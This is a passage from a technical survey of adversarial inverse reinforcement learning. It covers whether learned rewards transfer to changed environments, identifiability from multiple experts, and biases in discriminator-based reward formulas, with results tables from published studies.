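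The experiments are more persuasive than either explanation. Zhang and colleagues learned a reward in a source environment with PPO or SAC, then trained a new policy on that reward in a changed environment, again with PPO or SAC. They tried three pairs of mazes and two changes to a simulated four-legged "ant", disabling some of its legs or doubling their length. In all five cases, policies trained with SAC on rewards learned with PPO performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy. Both algorithms learned rewards in the same source environments, so a lack of information in the demonstrations cannot explain the difference.

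As written, the algorithm transfers AIRL's whole training reward, f − log π, instead of g alone. If the experiments did the same, their success is not evidence for a theorem about g.

### When the true reward depends on actions

The state-only assumption is often doubtful. Drivers may dislike braking hard or changing lanes, and robots use energy when they move. Sometimes we can tell from the demonstrations that the assumption is wrong. Suppose an expert can choose between two states and receives a reward of −1 for moving in either direction and 0 for staying. The expert stays put about 73 per cent of the time in both states. To explain this with a state-only reward, state 1 would have to be more valuable than state 2 and state 2 more valuable than state 1, so no state-only reward fits the demonstrations.

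In other cases the error goes unnoticed, because an expert who likes pressing certain buttons can behave exactly like one who likes the state the buttons lead to. AIRL with a state-only reward will always infer a liking for the state. If the buttons were rewired, the first expert would keep pressing the same ones, while the learner would look for new ones that lead to the state. No amount of data from the original environment can show which interpretation is right, but data from a second environment often can.

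### Watching more than one expert

Each expert's behaviour leaves a family of possible rewards, one for each choice of v. If two experts have the same reward but face different dynamics or use different discount factors, their reward must belong to both families. Two candidates that fit both experts can differ only by a change that counts as shaping in both environments:

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′), for every state and action.

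Tildes mark the second expert's discount factor, dynamics and potential. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if this equation holds only when w or w̃ is constant. The two experts then determine the reward up to a constant, even if the reward depends on actions. There are nk equations and only 2n unknowns, so the condition is plausible when actions have varied effects. In the earlier two-state world, a second expert with swapped controls is enough.

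Changing the discount factor helps because an impatient expert acts mainly on immediate rewards, while a patient one also considers later ones. In an environment with 10 states and 5 actions, Cao and colleagues fitted a reward to one expert with γ = 0.95. The fitted reward reproduced the expert's policy almost perfectly but was not the true reward. Adding a second expert with γ = 0.25 cut the error about tenfold.

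Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the condition in a form that is easier to check. They place the matrices I − γ₁T₁(a) and I − γ₂T₂(a) side by side for each action a, then stack the results for all actions. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. Its columns correspond to the 2|S| unknown values of the two experts, and its rank cannot reach 2|S| because behaviour does not determine the constant. In all 100 random environments they tried, with 18 states each, the rank was 35, as required.

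By the same test, experts with two different discount factors in the same environment are enough to recover the reward only if that environment already satisfies the condition for recovering a state-only reward from one expert. In the coin-flip world, patient and impatient experts behave identically.

Some rewards cannot be recovered from demonstrations, no matter how many experts provide them. Rolland and colleagues proved this for environments with an *exogenous* variable, one that evolves regardless of the agent's actions or the rest of the state, such as the weather or a stock market. A driver may love sunshine, but driving doesn't affect the weather, so this preference doesn't change how they drive.

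Such gaps are often harmless because, for example, a new car cannot change the weather either. Rolland and colleagues therefore gave a test for transfer to one particular environment. A reward that fits the observed experts is guaranteed to work there if and only if watching an expert in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further. In a gridworld where wind pushes the agent, observing four experts under different winds was enough for the learned reward to transfer to other wind distributions, although the true reward was still not determined.

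Their model of a firm's investment decisions, where productivity varies at random, gave a similar result. The matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799, but the reward still transferred to a third setting with different productivity shocks. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, as Abbeel and Ng had for driving, they could determine it exactly.

A single expert can be enough to identify the reward if the task has a known deadline. On the last step, the expert considers only the immediate reward and any known final payoff, while earlier choices also reflect the future. The expert's policy therefore changes as the deadline approaches, providing variation that would otherwise require several experts. Cao and colleagues proved that this variation determines a reward that does not change over time, provided that the available actions lead to sufficiently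 varied paths through the states.

### Finite demonstrations

All these results assume that the learner knows the experts' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a small error in the policies can lead to a completely wrong reward, even when the rank test succeeds.

In their example, two experts earn 1 per step in a good state and 0 in a bad one. In the first expert's environment, the next state is bad with probability 0.75 whatever the expert does. In the second expert's environment, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in the bad state raises it to 0.25 + β. The rank test succeeds for any β above zero, but for small β, the exact opposite of the true reward explains both experts almost perfectly.

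With β = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the second expert takes the harmful action in the bad state about 49.8 per cent of the time, while an expert with the opposite reward would take it about 50.2 per cent of the time. Telling the two experts apart with reasonable confidence requires about 200,000 recorded choices in that state. Mistaking one reward for the other matters in a new environment where the agent can choose whether to stay in the good state. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, an agent trained on the true reward stays about 66 per cent of the time, and one trained on the opposite reward stays about 36 per cent of the time.

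The rank test only checks whether the two families of rewards have more than a constant shift in common. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how sharply the families cross, using the *second principal angle* between the two environments, θ₂. The first is always zero because both families allow a constant shift. Two slightly blurred lines on a map fix a position well if they cross at a right angle, but they overlap for a long way if they are nearly parallel. Similarly, a larger θ₂ fixes the reward more precisely when each family is known only approximately.

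Suppose the learned reward makes each expert at most ε̂ short of optimal. The policy trained on it in any new environment is then short of optimal under the true reward by at most

ε = ε̂ / (C sin²(θ₂/2)),

where C depends on the problem and the entropy bonus. Halving a small angle therefore makes the bound four times as large. The constant is also unfavourable. For the usual entropy bonus, 1/C contains the factor exp(2R/((1 − γ)τ)), where R is the largest possible reward and τ the weight of the bonus. With γ = 0.9 and R = τ = 1, this factor alone is about 485 million. It is a worst-case figure, and the bound may be far from tight, but it offers little reassurance for a realistic number of demonstrations.

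They tested the effect of the angle in a gridworld with one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different and increased the angle. As the angle grew, the learned reward came closer to the true one and worked better both in a south wind and with rearranged controls.

With one expert and no restrictions on the reward, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour could guarantee transfer only to similar dynamics. Their bound on the loss grows with the *largest* principal angle between the old environment and the new one. Differences between environments, which help when learning from two experts, therefore become a source of error when transferring a reward learned from one.

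## Tests of the learned reward in changed environments

Most theorems on transfer assume that the expert's policy is known exactly, but in experiments the reward is learned from a few dozen recordings. Researchers test the learned reward in three ways that are easy to confuse. *Same-environment retraining* discards the learner's policy, trains a new one on the learned reward in the original environment, and scores the new policy by the true reward. *Changed-environment retraining* does the same in an environment with altered dynamics. *Direct comparison* measures how closely the learned reward follows the true one over a sample of states and actions, usually as a correlation.

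The results can differ widely, as the car behind the lorry shows. If the potential is 1 beside the lorry and 0 elsewhere, and the shaped reward is stored as a score for each state and action, this reward passes the same-environment test perfectly, because shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Its correlation with the true reward over the six state-action pairs is 0.67. But in the car with swapped controls, staying behind the lorry now gives a reward of −0.1 per step, or −1 in total, while overtaking gives −1.99, so the best policy never overtakes.

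Raising the potential to 2 lowers the correlation to 0.43. But if that reward takes the actual next state as an input, the potentials cancel under any dynamics and the rewired car overtakes correctly, which it does not do with the higher-correlation reward.

### Random problems, a maze and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first compared two versions of AIRL on small random problems, each with 16 states, 4 actions, random transition probabilities and a reward of 1 for taking any action in one particular state. The version with a state-only reward recovered the true reward up to a constant, while the version whose reward could depend on actions learned a shaped reward. Random transitions almost always satisfy the condition that Cao and colleagues later proved sufficient, and a table can represent any reward for so few states. The experiment therefore confirms the theory where its assumptions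 hold.

Fu and colleagues then tested the learned reward in changed environments on two continuous control tasks. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. It has to pass the wall on the left during training, and for the test the wall moves so that it has to pass on the right. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" runs forward, and for the test they shrank and disabled its two front legs. Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this makes the disabled joints about 150 times harder to move. Copying the healthy ant's sideways gait is useless here, because the disabled ant has to turn to face forward and crawl on its hind legs.

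The experts in all these tests were programs that Fu and colleagues trained on the true reward using trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the same algorithm that updated AIRL's policy. They did not give the learner that reward. These programs fit AIRL's behavioural model far better than people are likely to. The scores are means over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Inputs to the reward | Maze | Disabled ant |
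|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | State only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, old policy reused | – | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | – | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The most informative comparison is between the two versions of AIRL, which differ only in whether the reward can depend on the action. With the state-action reward, the new agent in the maze headed down the old path, which the wall now blocked. The GAIL score is less informative because it comes from a policy reused without retraining, not from a learned reward. GAN-GCL failed even with a state-only reward, but it had also done badly on most tasks where the environment stayed the same.

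State-only AIRL almost matched the true reward in the maze, but on the ant it reached only 41 per cent of the true reward's score. A plausible reason, given by Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is that the true reward in such locomotion tasks includes a penalty for large actions, which a state-only reward cannot express. When they trained disabled ants on AIRL's state-only reward, the ants moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps. Because of the penalty, the ant's true reward violates the assumption behind the transfer theorem, but AIRL still recovered enough of it to make the ant crawl forward.

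### The price of leaving out actions

Restricting the learned reward to depend only on the state helps with transfer but can hurt ordinary imitation. Fu and colleagues measured this with 50 demonstrations per task, and Qureshi and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20.

| Task | State and action (Fu) | State only (Fu) | Expert (Fu) | State and action (Qureshi) | State only (Qureshi) | Expert (Qureshi) |
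|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 1839.8 | 891.9 | 1811.2 | 1826.3 | 121.1 | 2139.8 |
| Ant | 1238.6 | 1089.3 | 1537.9 | 645.9 | 271.3 | 935.1 |
| Swimmer | 139.1 | 136.4 | 141.1 | 49.5 | 33.2 | 76.2 |
| Pendulum | −204.7 | −221.5 | −179.6 | −118.1 | −134.8 | −100.1 |

State-only AIRL lost about half its half-cheetah score in the original experiments and more than nine-tenths in the repetition. Some loss is likely under AIRL's formula, because the discriminator is perfect only if f equals the log of the expert's policy. If the expert avoids large actions regardless of the states they lead to, there may be no state-only g and potential h that produce this f, so the learned reward may not fully describe the expert's behaviour.

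The size of the loss also depends on the implementation. Arnob used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm to test four combinations of reward and policy update, and got the best imitation from a state-only reward.

### Changing the shaping term

Qureshi and colleagues wanted a reward that could include action penalties and still transfer. Their method, empowerment-regularised AIRL, lets g depend on the action but replaces the freely learned potential h with *empowerment*, a measure of how strongly an agent's choice of action influences what happens next. A state from which the agent can reach many different states has high empowerment. The method estimates empowerment separately, using the learner's own trajectories. It also trains the policy towards high empowerment to keep it from copying the demonstrations too narrowly.

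A new policy trained on the resulting reward scored 348.4 on the disabled ant, compared with 175.5 for state-only AIRL and 432.7 for the true reward. In the maze, it scored −7.01, compared with −8.07 for state-only AIRL and −4.98 for the true reward. State-action AIRL scored 46.1 on the ant in these experiments, which is still poor but much better than in the original experiments.

These are strong results, but a short calculation suggests that they need not carry over to other tasks. Write Φ for empowerment and suppose the dynamics are deterministic. At AIRL's optimum, f equals the expert's advantage:

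g(s,a) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = r(s,a) + γV(s') − V(s).

Rearranging gives

g(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ[V(s') − Φ(s')] − [V(s) − Φ(s)].

The learned g is thus the true reward shaped by the potential V − Φ. Fixing the potential in advance removes the ambiguity, but it recovers the true reward only if empowerment equals the expert's value function up to a constant. The two generally differ, since a state can offer much freedom of movement and still be far from the goal. The extra term in the policy's objective also shifts the optimum, which makes the method harder to analyse without guaranteeing that it recovers the true reward.

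### Carrying over a policy instead of a reward

*oIRL* (2020) divides the task among *options*, smaller policies that each have their own starting states and stopping rule. A higher-level policy picks which option to run. Each option has its own discriminator and state-only reward, so running to a block and pushing it, for example, can have separate rewards.

Its transfer tests took the trained policy and ran it in the new environment without retraining. They therefore measure how robust the policy is, even though the stated aim was a portable reward. One test shortened a single leg of the ant. The results look deceptively similar to those for the disabled ant:

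| Study | What it carries over | AIRL | Best variant | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Reward | 130.3 | – | 315.5 |
| Qureshi and colleagues | Reward | 175.5 | 348.4 | 432.7 |
| *oIRL* | Policy | 134.3 | 167.1 | 335.4 |

AIRL reaches about 40 per cent of the true reward's score in all three studies. This agreement is largely a coincidence, because the ant's injuries differ between studies and only two of the studies retrained it.

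The best variant in *oIRL* used four options. The two-option variant scored 122.6, lower than plain AIRL. No method worked well when the ant's legs were doubled in length. AIRL scored −11.6 and the better option-based version scored 4.7, compared with 142.9 for the true reward. Options helped more when the task had distinct stages. When a long-legged ant had to push a block aside to reach a goal, it scored 0.55 with four options and 0.02 with AIRL, compared with 0.90 for the true reward.

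Retraining on the option rewards could bias the agent toward some options regardless of what they achieve. The paper's analysis shows that each option's reward equals the true reward plus a constant, which can differ between options. A single shared constant is harmless in a task that never ends, but with different constants the agent would receive more reward simply for running one option rather than another.

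### Attempts to reproduce the transfer

Later attempts to repeat AIRL's transfer had mixed results. Arnob combined AIRL's discriminator with soft actor-critic (SAC) to reduce the amount of interaction with the environment, and built the policy by multiplying several simpler policies to make it easier to retrain. After retraining in the changed maze and on the disabled ant, Arnob concluded that the learned reward helps a policy cope with new dynamics when no demonstrations of the new task exist. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that rewards learned with SAC transfer poorly.

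*f-IRL* (2020) fits a reward by matching how often the learner and the expert visit each state. Using Fu and colleagues' code for the ant, the researchers learned a reward from 16 expert trajectories, then disabled two of the ant's legs and trained a new policy on that reward. Under the new policy, the ant crawled forward, using the disabled legs as supports. The researchers could not reproduce AIRL's published performance, so they compared their results with the figures Fu and colleagues had reported.

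That choice favoured AIRL, but it made the comparison hard to interpret. The *f-IRL* policies learned to crawl with SAC, while AIRL's had used TRPO, and Zhang and colleagues found that the retraining algorithm affects the score. A better result could therefore come from a better reward or a better way of optimising it. Using the same algorithm to retrain on every method's reward, and on the true reward for comparison, would separate the two effects.

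In some applications, the demonstrator and learner have different dynamics from the start, as when one car learns from recordings of another with different brakes. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) bound the resulting loss in performance, compared with learning from an expert who has the learner's own dynamics. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, a difference of one percentage point in the probabilities of where actions lead can reduce the return by up to 1.8, when the maximum possible return is 10. They show that the bound is tight and propose training the learner against an opponent that perturbs its dynamics. This method protects a policy during training, which is a different problem from reusing a reward that has already been learned.

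### States missing from the recordings

Even a correctly restricted reward can fail if the new environment leads the agent to places the expert never visited. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for a group of demonstrators with different rewards. In their example, a city is closing a train line, and its planners want to predict how commuters will re-route. The commuters differ in how much they care about speed, cost and crowding, and each has used only part of the network.

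One of the methods they compared was IQ-Learn, which Divyansh Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021. IQ-Learn has no separate reward network or discriminator. It learns a soft action-value function Q, from which the maximum causal entropy formulas give the policy, the value V and the reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s'), summing over next states s'.

This avoids AIRL's adversarial training, but shaped rewards still fit the expert's behavior equally well. In states the demonstrations don't cover, they don't even show which actions the expert prefers.

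Tran and colleagues' method fills these gaps by pooling data from the demonstrators. It assumes that their log-policies are, up to a constant in each state, weighted combinations of a few shared patterns, so one person's choices in a state help to predict another's. The method learns the patterns and each person's weights, computes a reward for every pattern, and combines the results into a separate reward for each person. A policy leaves one free number per state in the reward, which the method fixes by assuming that a chosen weighted average of the reward over actions is known in each state.

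They ran a changed-environment test in a simulated recommender system whose users tire of topics they have seen too often. They made each user's favourite genre increasingly scarce, which pushed users into states they had rarely visited, and computed new policies from the learned rewards. With no change to the environment, IQ-Learn and behaviour cloning were competitive. The methods separated as users spent more time in states absent from their own recordings. For each additional 0.1 of their time spent there, the normalised return changed as follows:

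| Method | Change in return (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | −17.1 |
| GenPQR | −17.6 |
| Pooled low-rank method | +2.6 |

GenPQR computes rewards with the same formula as the pooled method but treats each user separately. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the pooled method runs from −3.2 to 8.3, so the experiment detected no change in its return.

Another experiment supports the explanation that coverage is responsible. Tran and colleagues deleted recordings from the users whose data best revealed a particular shared pattern in certain states. As a control, they deleted the same number of recordings regardless of the pattern. The error in the targeted pattern grew steadily as they made more targeted deletions, and by more than the loss of data alone could explain.

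The transfer result comes from a single simulated environment in which the method had an exact model of the new dynamics. Tran and colleagues also used a driving task and a navigation task, but ordinary trajectories in those tasks already covered the features that mattered, so changing the dynamics didn't produce a clean test. They did not compare their method with AIRL, but the transfer experiment exposes a weakness that AIRL shares, because a state-only reward is also a guess in states that neither the expert nor the learner has visited.

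### Rewards learned without a loop

AIRL alternates between improving a reward and improving a policy, which is slow and can be unstable. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the alternation. The method starts with a *diffusion policy*, which produces an action by refining random noise step by step. The policy learns which direction to change an action in to make it more typical of the expert. This direction is given by the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to the action. Under the maximum causal entropy model, log π = Q − V. Since V does not depend on the action, this is also the gradient of Q.

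The method fits a network to this gradient, which determines Q up to an unknown number b(s) in each state. It chooses b to keep the implied rewards small and to give finished states a value of zero, then computes the reward from Q and V. On a transition from s to s', b changes the reward by b(s) − γb(s'), which is reward shaping with the potential −b. The preference for small rewards therefore selects one member of the shaping family, with no evidence in the demonstrations that it is the expert's. Including b is still useful in practice, because performance fell on every task when Chen and colleagues left it out.

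In three mazes and a simulated kitchen, they tested the learned reward by using it to train a new policy in the same environment. For two manipulation tasks, they checked whether the reward distinguished good trajectories from bad ones. The method matched or beat most competitors and took 41 to 69 per cent less time than the fastest of them, including the time to train the diffusion policy. When they compared the learned rewards directly with the true reward, the average correlation over all six tasks was 0.77 for the new method, 0.66 for AIRL and 0.53 for IQ-Learn.

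Chen and colleagues describe the recovered rewards as "transferable", but these tests don't change the dynamics, and measuring correlation is a poor substitute for doing so. AIRL's average correlation is 0.66, almost the same as the 0.67 of the shaped reward that left the rewired car permanently behind the lorry.

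## How the reward formula shapes what is learned

The transfer tests concern the reward extracted after training. During training, the policy learns from a different reward, computed from the discriminator's output D. GAIL uses −log(1 − D), and AIRL uses log D − log(1 − D), which for its discriminator equals f − log π. Some implementations use log D. All three rewards increase as the policy's behavior looks more like the expert's, but their signs differ.

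| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | −2.303 | −2.197 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.303 | −0.105 | 2.197 |

### Rewards for staying alive

The sign would not matter in a task that never ends, because adding a constant to every reward does not change which behaviour is best. But many tasks do end, for example when a walking robot falls or a robot arm reaches its target, and most implementations then count all later rewards as zero. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that this biases the learner. Whatever the expert did, the learner gains by prolonging the episode under −log(1 − D), where every reward is positive, and by ending it under log D, where every reward is negative. If D is 0.5 throughout and γ = 0.99, carrying on forever is worth 0.693/0.01 = 69.3 under the first formula and −69.3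 under the second, while stopping is worth 0 under both.

In their example, the expert moves from the start to a midpoint and then to the goal. Another policy returns once from the midpoint to the start before finishing. The move from start to midpoint makes up half of the steps for both. The move from midpoint to goal makes up the other half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the second policy's, and the backward move makes up the remaining quarter. The best discriminator between the two therefore gives D = 1/2 for the move from start to midpoint, 2/3 for the move from midpoint to goal and 0 for the backward move.

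GAIL's formula turns these into rewards of 0.693, 1.099 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78, while the detour earns 0.693 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.693 + 0.97 × 1.099 = 2.44. Going back and forth forever would earn about 35 under the same discriminator.

AIRL's formula removes the incentive to loop here, because a move with D = 0 has a reward of minus infinity. But it introduces a different bias early in training, when the discriminator can easily recognise the untrained learner and most rewards are therefore negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that learners commonly end the episode early to avoid these negative rewards.

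### Giving the end of an episode a reward

Kostrikov and colleagues' solution is to learn a reward for having finished. They add an *absorbing state*, which follows every real ending and leads only to itself, to both the expert's recordings and the learner's. An extra input to the discriminator marks this state. If its reward is r_abs, the last step of an episode is now worth

r(s,a) + γ r_abs / (1 − γ)

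instead of r(s,a) alone.

The incentive to end or prolong an episode now comes from the demonstrations. Suppose an expert robot never falls but the learner often does. The absorbing state then appears mainly in the learner's data, and the discriminator might give it D = 0.1. Under GAIL's formula, having fallen is worth 0.105/0.01 = 10.5, much less than the 69.3 for walking on with D = 0.5. If instead the expert always finishes and the learner is slow to finish, D might be 0.9 in the absorbing state, which makes having finished worth 230.

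A reward extracted with AIRL can have the same problem, because its unknown constant could stop a retrained robot arm from ever finishing its task.

Kostrikov and colleagues measured the bias on a simulated one-legged hopper, whose episodes end when it falls. They gave the learner no demonstrations and fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the learner received the same positive reward at every step. It still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behaviour cloning. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned from the expert.

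They also tested a simulated robot arm that had to touch a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. People demonstrated both tasks in virtual reality. With GAIL's formula and no absorbing state, the learner failed completely despite 600 recorded demonstrations. With the absorbing state, it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

The bias also varies between implementations of the same algorithm. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built a three-state world where the agent can continue or end the episode early. Every step earns 1 in the first version and −1 in the second. Two public implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first version and did worse than random in the second, while a third did the opposite.

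### Episodes that end in failure

The absorbing state is the same however an episode ends, which can be a problem when some endings are failures. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, compared the formulas in five gridworlds. In the last three, the agent can also end the episode by failing, either by opening the wrong one of four doors, opening a blue door before a red one, or touching lava. The table gives percentage success rates.

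| Training reward | Empty room | Locked door | Four doors | Red, then blue | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| log D | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| log 0.5, a constant | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Absorbing state | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

With four doors, the absorbing-state method did about as well as choosing a door at random. Jena and colleagues think this happened because a large reward for finishing can hide the difference between the right ending and a wrong one. An agent trained with a constant negative reward, which uses no demonstrations, solved the empty room every time.

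Jena and colleagues conclude that AIRL's formula overcomes both biases, but their tests can't fully support this. All five tasks require the agent to finish, so a bias towards ending early does less harm than it would in training a robot to walk. They also used their own version of Kostrikov and colleagues' method, with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm.

### Three ways to measure a mismatch

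The formulas also lead to different behaviour when the learner cannot match the expert exactly. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, explain this using *divergences*, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are and equal zero only when they are identical. Here the distributions are the expert's and learner's occupancy measures, ρ_E and ρ_π, scaled to sum to 1.

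- The *forward KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence*, KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π) = Σ ρ_E log(ρ_E/ρ_π), is large when the learner rarely does something that the expert does often.
- The *reverse KL divergence*, KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) = Σ ρ_π log(ρ_π/ρ_E), is large when the learner often does something that the expert rarely does.
- The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is ½KL(ρ_E‖m) + ½KL(ρ_π‖m), where m is the average of the two distributions. It treats both kinds of mismatch equally and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.693.

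With the best discriminator, AIRL's reward is the log-odds ℓ = log(ρ_E/ρ_π). The learner's average reward is then −KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E), so maximising it minimises the reverse KL divergence. GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, because with the best discriminator the objective the learner minimises equals twice that divergence minus 2 log 2.

To minimize the forward KL divergence, Ghasemipour and colleagues proposed FAIRL, which uses the reward −ℓ exp(ℓ). Since exp(ℓ) = ρ_E/ρ_π, the learner's average reward is Σ ρ_E log(ρ_π/ρ_E) = −KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π).

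These results assume that all episodes have the same length or the same chance of ending at every step. When the learner can influence how long an episode lasts, the survival and termination biases come back.

### One route or a blur of two

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, use the example of drivers who steer around an obstacle on either side. Suppose 80 per cent of demonstrations pass on the left, 20 per cent pass on the right, and none hit the obstacle. The learner's policy is a single bell curve over steering angles, so it can commit to one side or spread over both, in which case it sometimes steers into the middle. Treating each run as one choice gives these divergences:

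| Learner's runs (left / right / hits obstacle) | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0 / 0 | infinite | 0.22 | 0.075 |
| 0 / 100% / 0 | infinite | 1.61 | 0.423 |
| 50% / 20% / 30% | 0.38 | infinite | 0.121 |
| 70% / 20% / 10% | 0.11 | infinite | 0.036 |

Under forward KL, a blur covering both sides scores better than always going left, because ignoring either side carries an infinite penalty while hitting the obstacle carries no direct penalty. Under reverse KL, always going left scores better, because doing anything the expert never does carries an infinite penalty. Under Jensen–Shannon, always going left scores better than a blur that crashes on 30 per cent of runs, but worse than one that crashes on 10 per cent.

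Ke and colleagues argue that reverse KL is safer because the learner at least does something that a demonstrator did. This is convincing when both routes are acceptable. Reverse KL also helps if the minority is unsafe, say because the right-hand route crosses a cycle lane, since the learner always goes left. But if the left-hand route crosses the cycle lane and only the careful minority goes right, reverse KL raises the share of unsafe runs from 80 to 100 per cent. Forward KL would keep some of the careful behaviour but add collisions. None of the divergences uses information about which group is safe, so a designer has to supply it, for example by reweighting the demonstrations.

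A learner trained with reverse KL can also get stuck on the less common route. If it starts on the right, moving gradually to the left would take it through the obstacle, where the penalty is infinite. Ke and colleagues note that the side it ends up on depends on its starting point as well as on the proportions in the data.

They computed the best available policies in a three-action choice problem and a small gridworld, with demonstrators who split evenly between two options. Minimizing reverse KL led to one of the demonstrated options, while minimizing forward KL or Jensen–Shannon led to policies that often did something undesirable in between. Their larger robot simulations are weaker evidence because the demonstrations had only one mode and training was so slow that they mixed some of the true reward into the learner's objective.

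Ghasemipour and colleagues compared AIRL and FAIRL on four robot simulations. On the ant with four demonstrations, FAIRL scored 6,607, AIRL 6,024 and behaviour cloning 82. Like FAIRL, cloning minimises a forward KL divergence, but only between action choices in states the expert visited. The researchers concluded that the adversarial methods do better because they match the expert's states, not because of the direction of the divergence. They left open whether favouring a single mode helps, since testing that would require experts who behave in several different ways.

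FAIRL's reward is also hard to use. In the driving example, a learner that goes left and right equally often gets −1.6 × log 1.6 = −0.75 for left and −0.4 × log 0.4 = 0.37 for right. A reinforcement-learning step that treats these rewards as fixed therefore makes the learner go right more often, even though the expert usually goes left. The average reward equals minus the forward KL divergence only if the rewards are recalculated as the policy changes. FAIRL can still help a poor learner, because its reward rises with D until D reaches about 0.27. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that FAIRL needed more careful tuning than AIRL on the ant.

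### Artificial and human demonstrations

The largest comparison of these design choices is *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), in which Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents and varied more than 50 settings. They used ten tasks, each with 11 demonstrations. The demonstrations came from programs for eight tasks and from people for the other two, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand.

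The results confirmed the survival bias. In five tasks, episodes varied in length and longer ones tended to mean better behaviour. Without an absorbing state, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas on these tasks, but adding one removed its advantage. FAIRL did so badly in the first round that Orsini and colleagues dropped it from the main experiment.

With an absorbing state, AIRL's formula did best on every task with artificial demonstrations, but −log(1 − D) did best with human ones. Orsini and colleagues suspect this is because the learner could not match the human demonstrators exactly. The demonstrators decided when they had finished, while the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps. People also pause to think, so their behaviour in a given state can vary. Reverse KL can impose an infinite penalty for a mismatch the learner cannot avoid, whereas the Jensen–Shannon penalty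 is bounded.

This explanation is plausible, but two tasks are too few to establish a general rule for human demonstrations. Some of the hammering demonstrations also earned low returns and were probably failures. It is safer to conclude that a ranking based on artificial demonstrations may not hold for human ones. This matters because most AIRL experiments use demonstrations from trained programs.

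The study compared training formulas rather than full versions of AIRL. Orsini and colleagues tested AIRL's discriminator separately and found that the shaping term made little difference, while including log π hurt performance, mainly with soft actor-critic. They measured only imitation performance and note that Fu and colleagues designed these features to recover transferable rewards.

### Searching for a better formula

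Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, searched for a formula automatically. They started with the formulas of GAIL, AIRL and FAIRL, plus log D. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, received pairs of formulas with their scores and wrote new ones that combined them. The researchers trained a policy with each candidate on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders and kept the candidates whose behaviour came closest to the expert's. The search tried 200 formulas in three hours, and the best was

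r = 0.5 × sigmoid(ℓ) × (tanh(ℓ) + 1),

where ℓ is again the discriminator's log-odds. Since sigmoid(ℓ) = D, this simplifies to D³/(D² + (1 − D)²). The reward is 0.001 at D = 0.1, 0.25 at D = 0.5 and 0.89 at D = 0.9. It gives almost nothing for behaviour that is clearly unlike the expert's, and it never exceeds 1. Chirra and colleagues think that these two properties make training more stable, because GAIL's formula still gives noticeable rewards to nearly random behaviour.

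On Space Invaders, the new formula's normalised return was 12.5 per cent higher than GAIL's. The new formula also beat all the older ones on two other simplified games that the search had not used. On a set of robot simulations, it had the highest mean score, but its median was slightly below AIRL's. Its advantage over GAIL depended on how the researchers regularised the discriminator to keep it from overfitting. It beat GAIL with three of the five options tested, including the one used in the search, and did worse with the other two, one of which was no regularisation.

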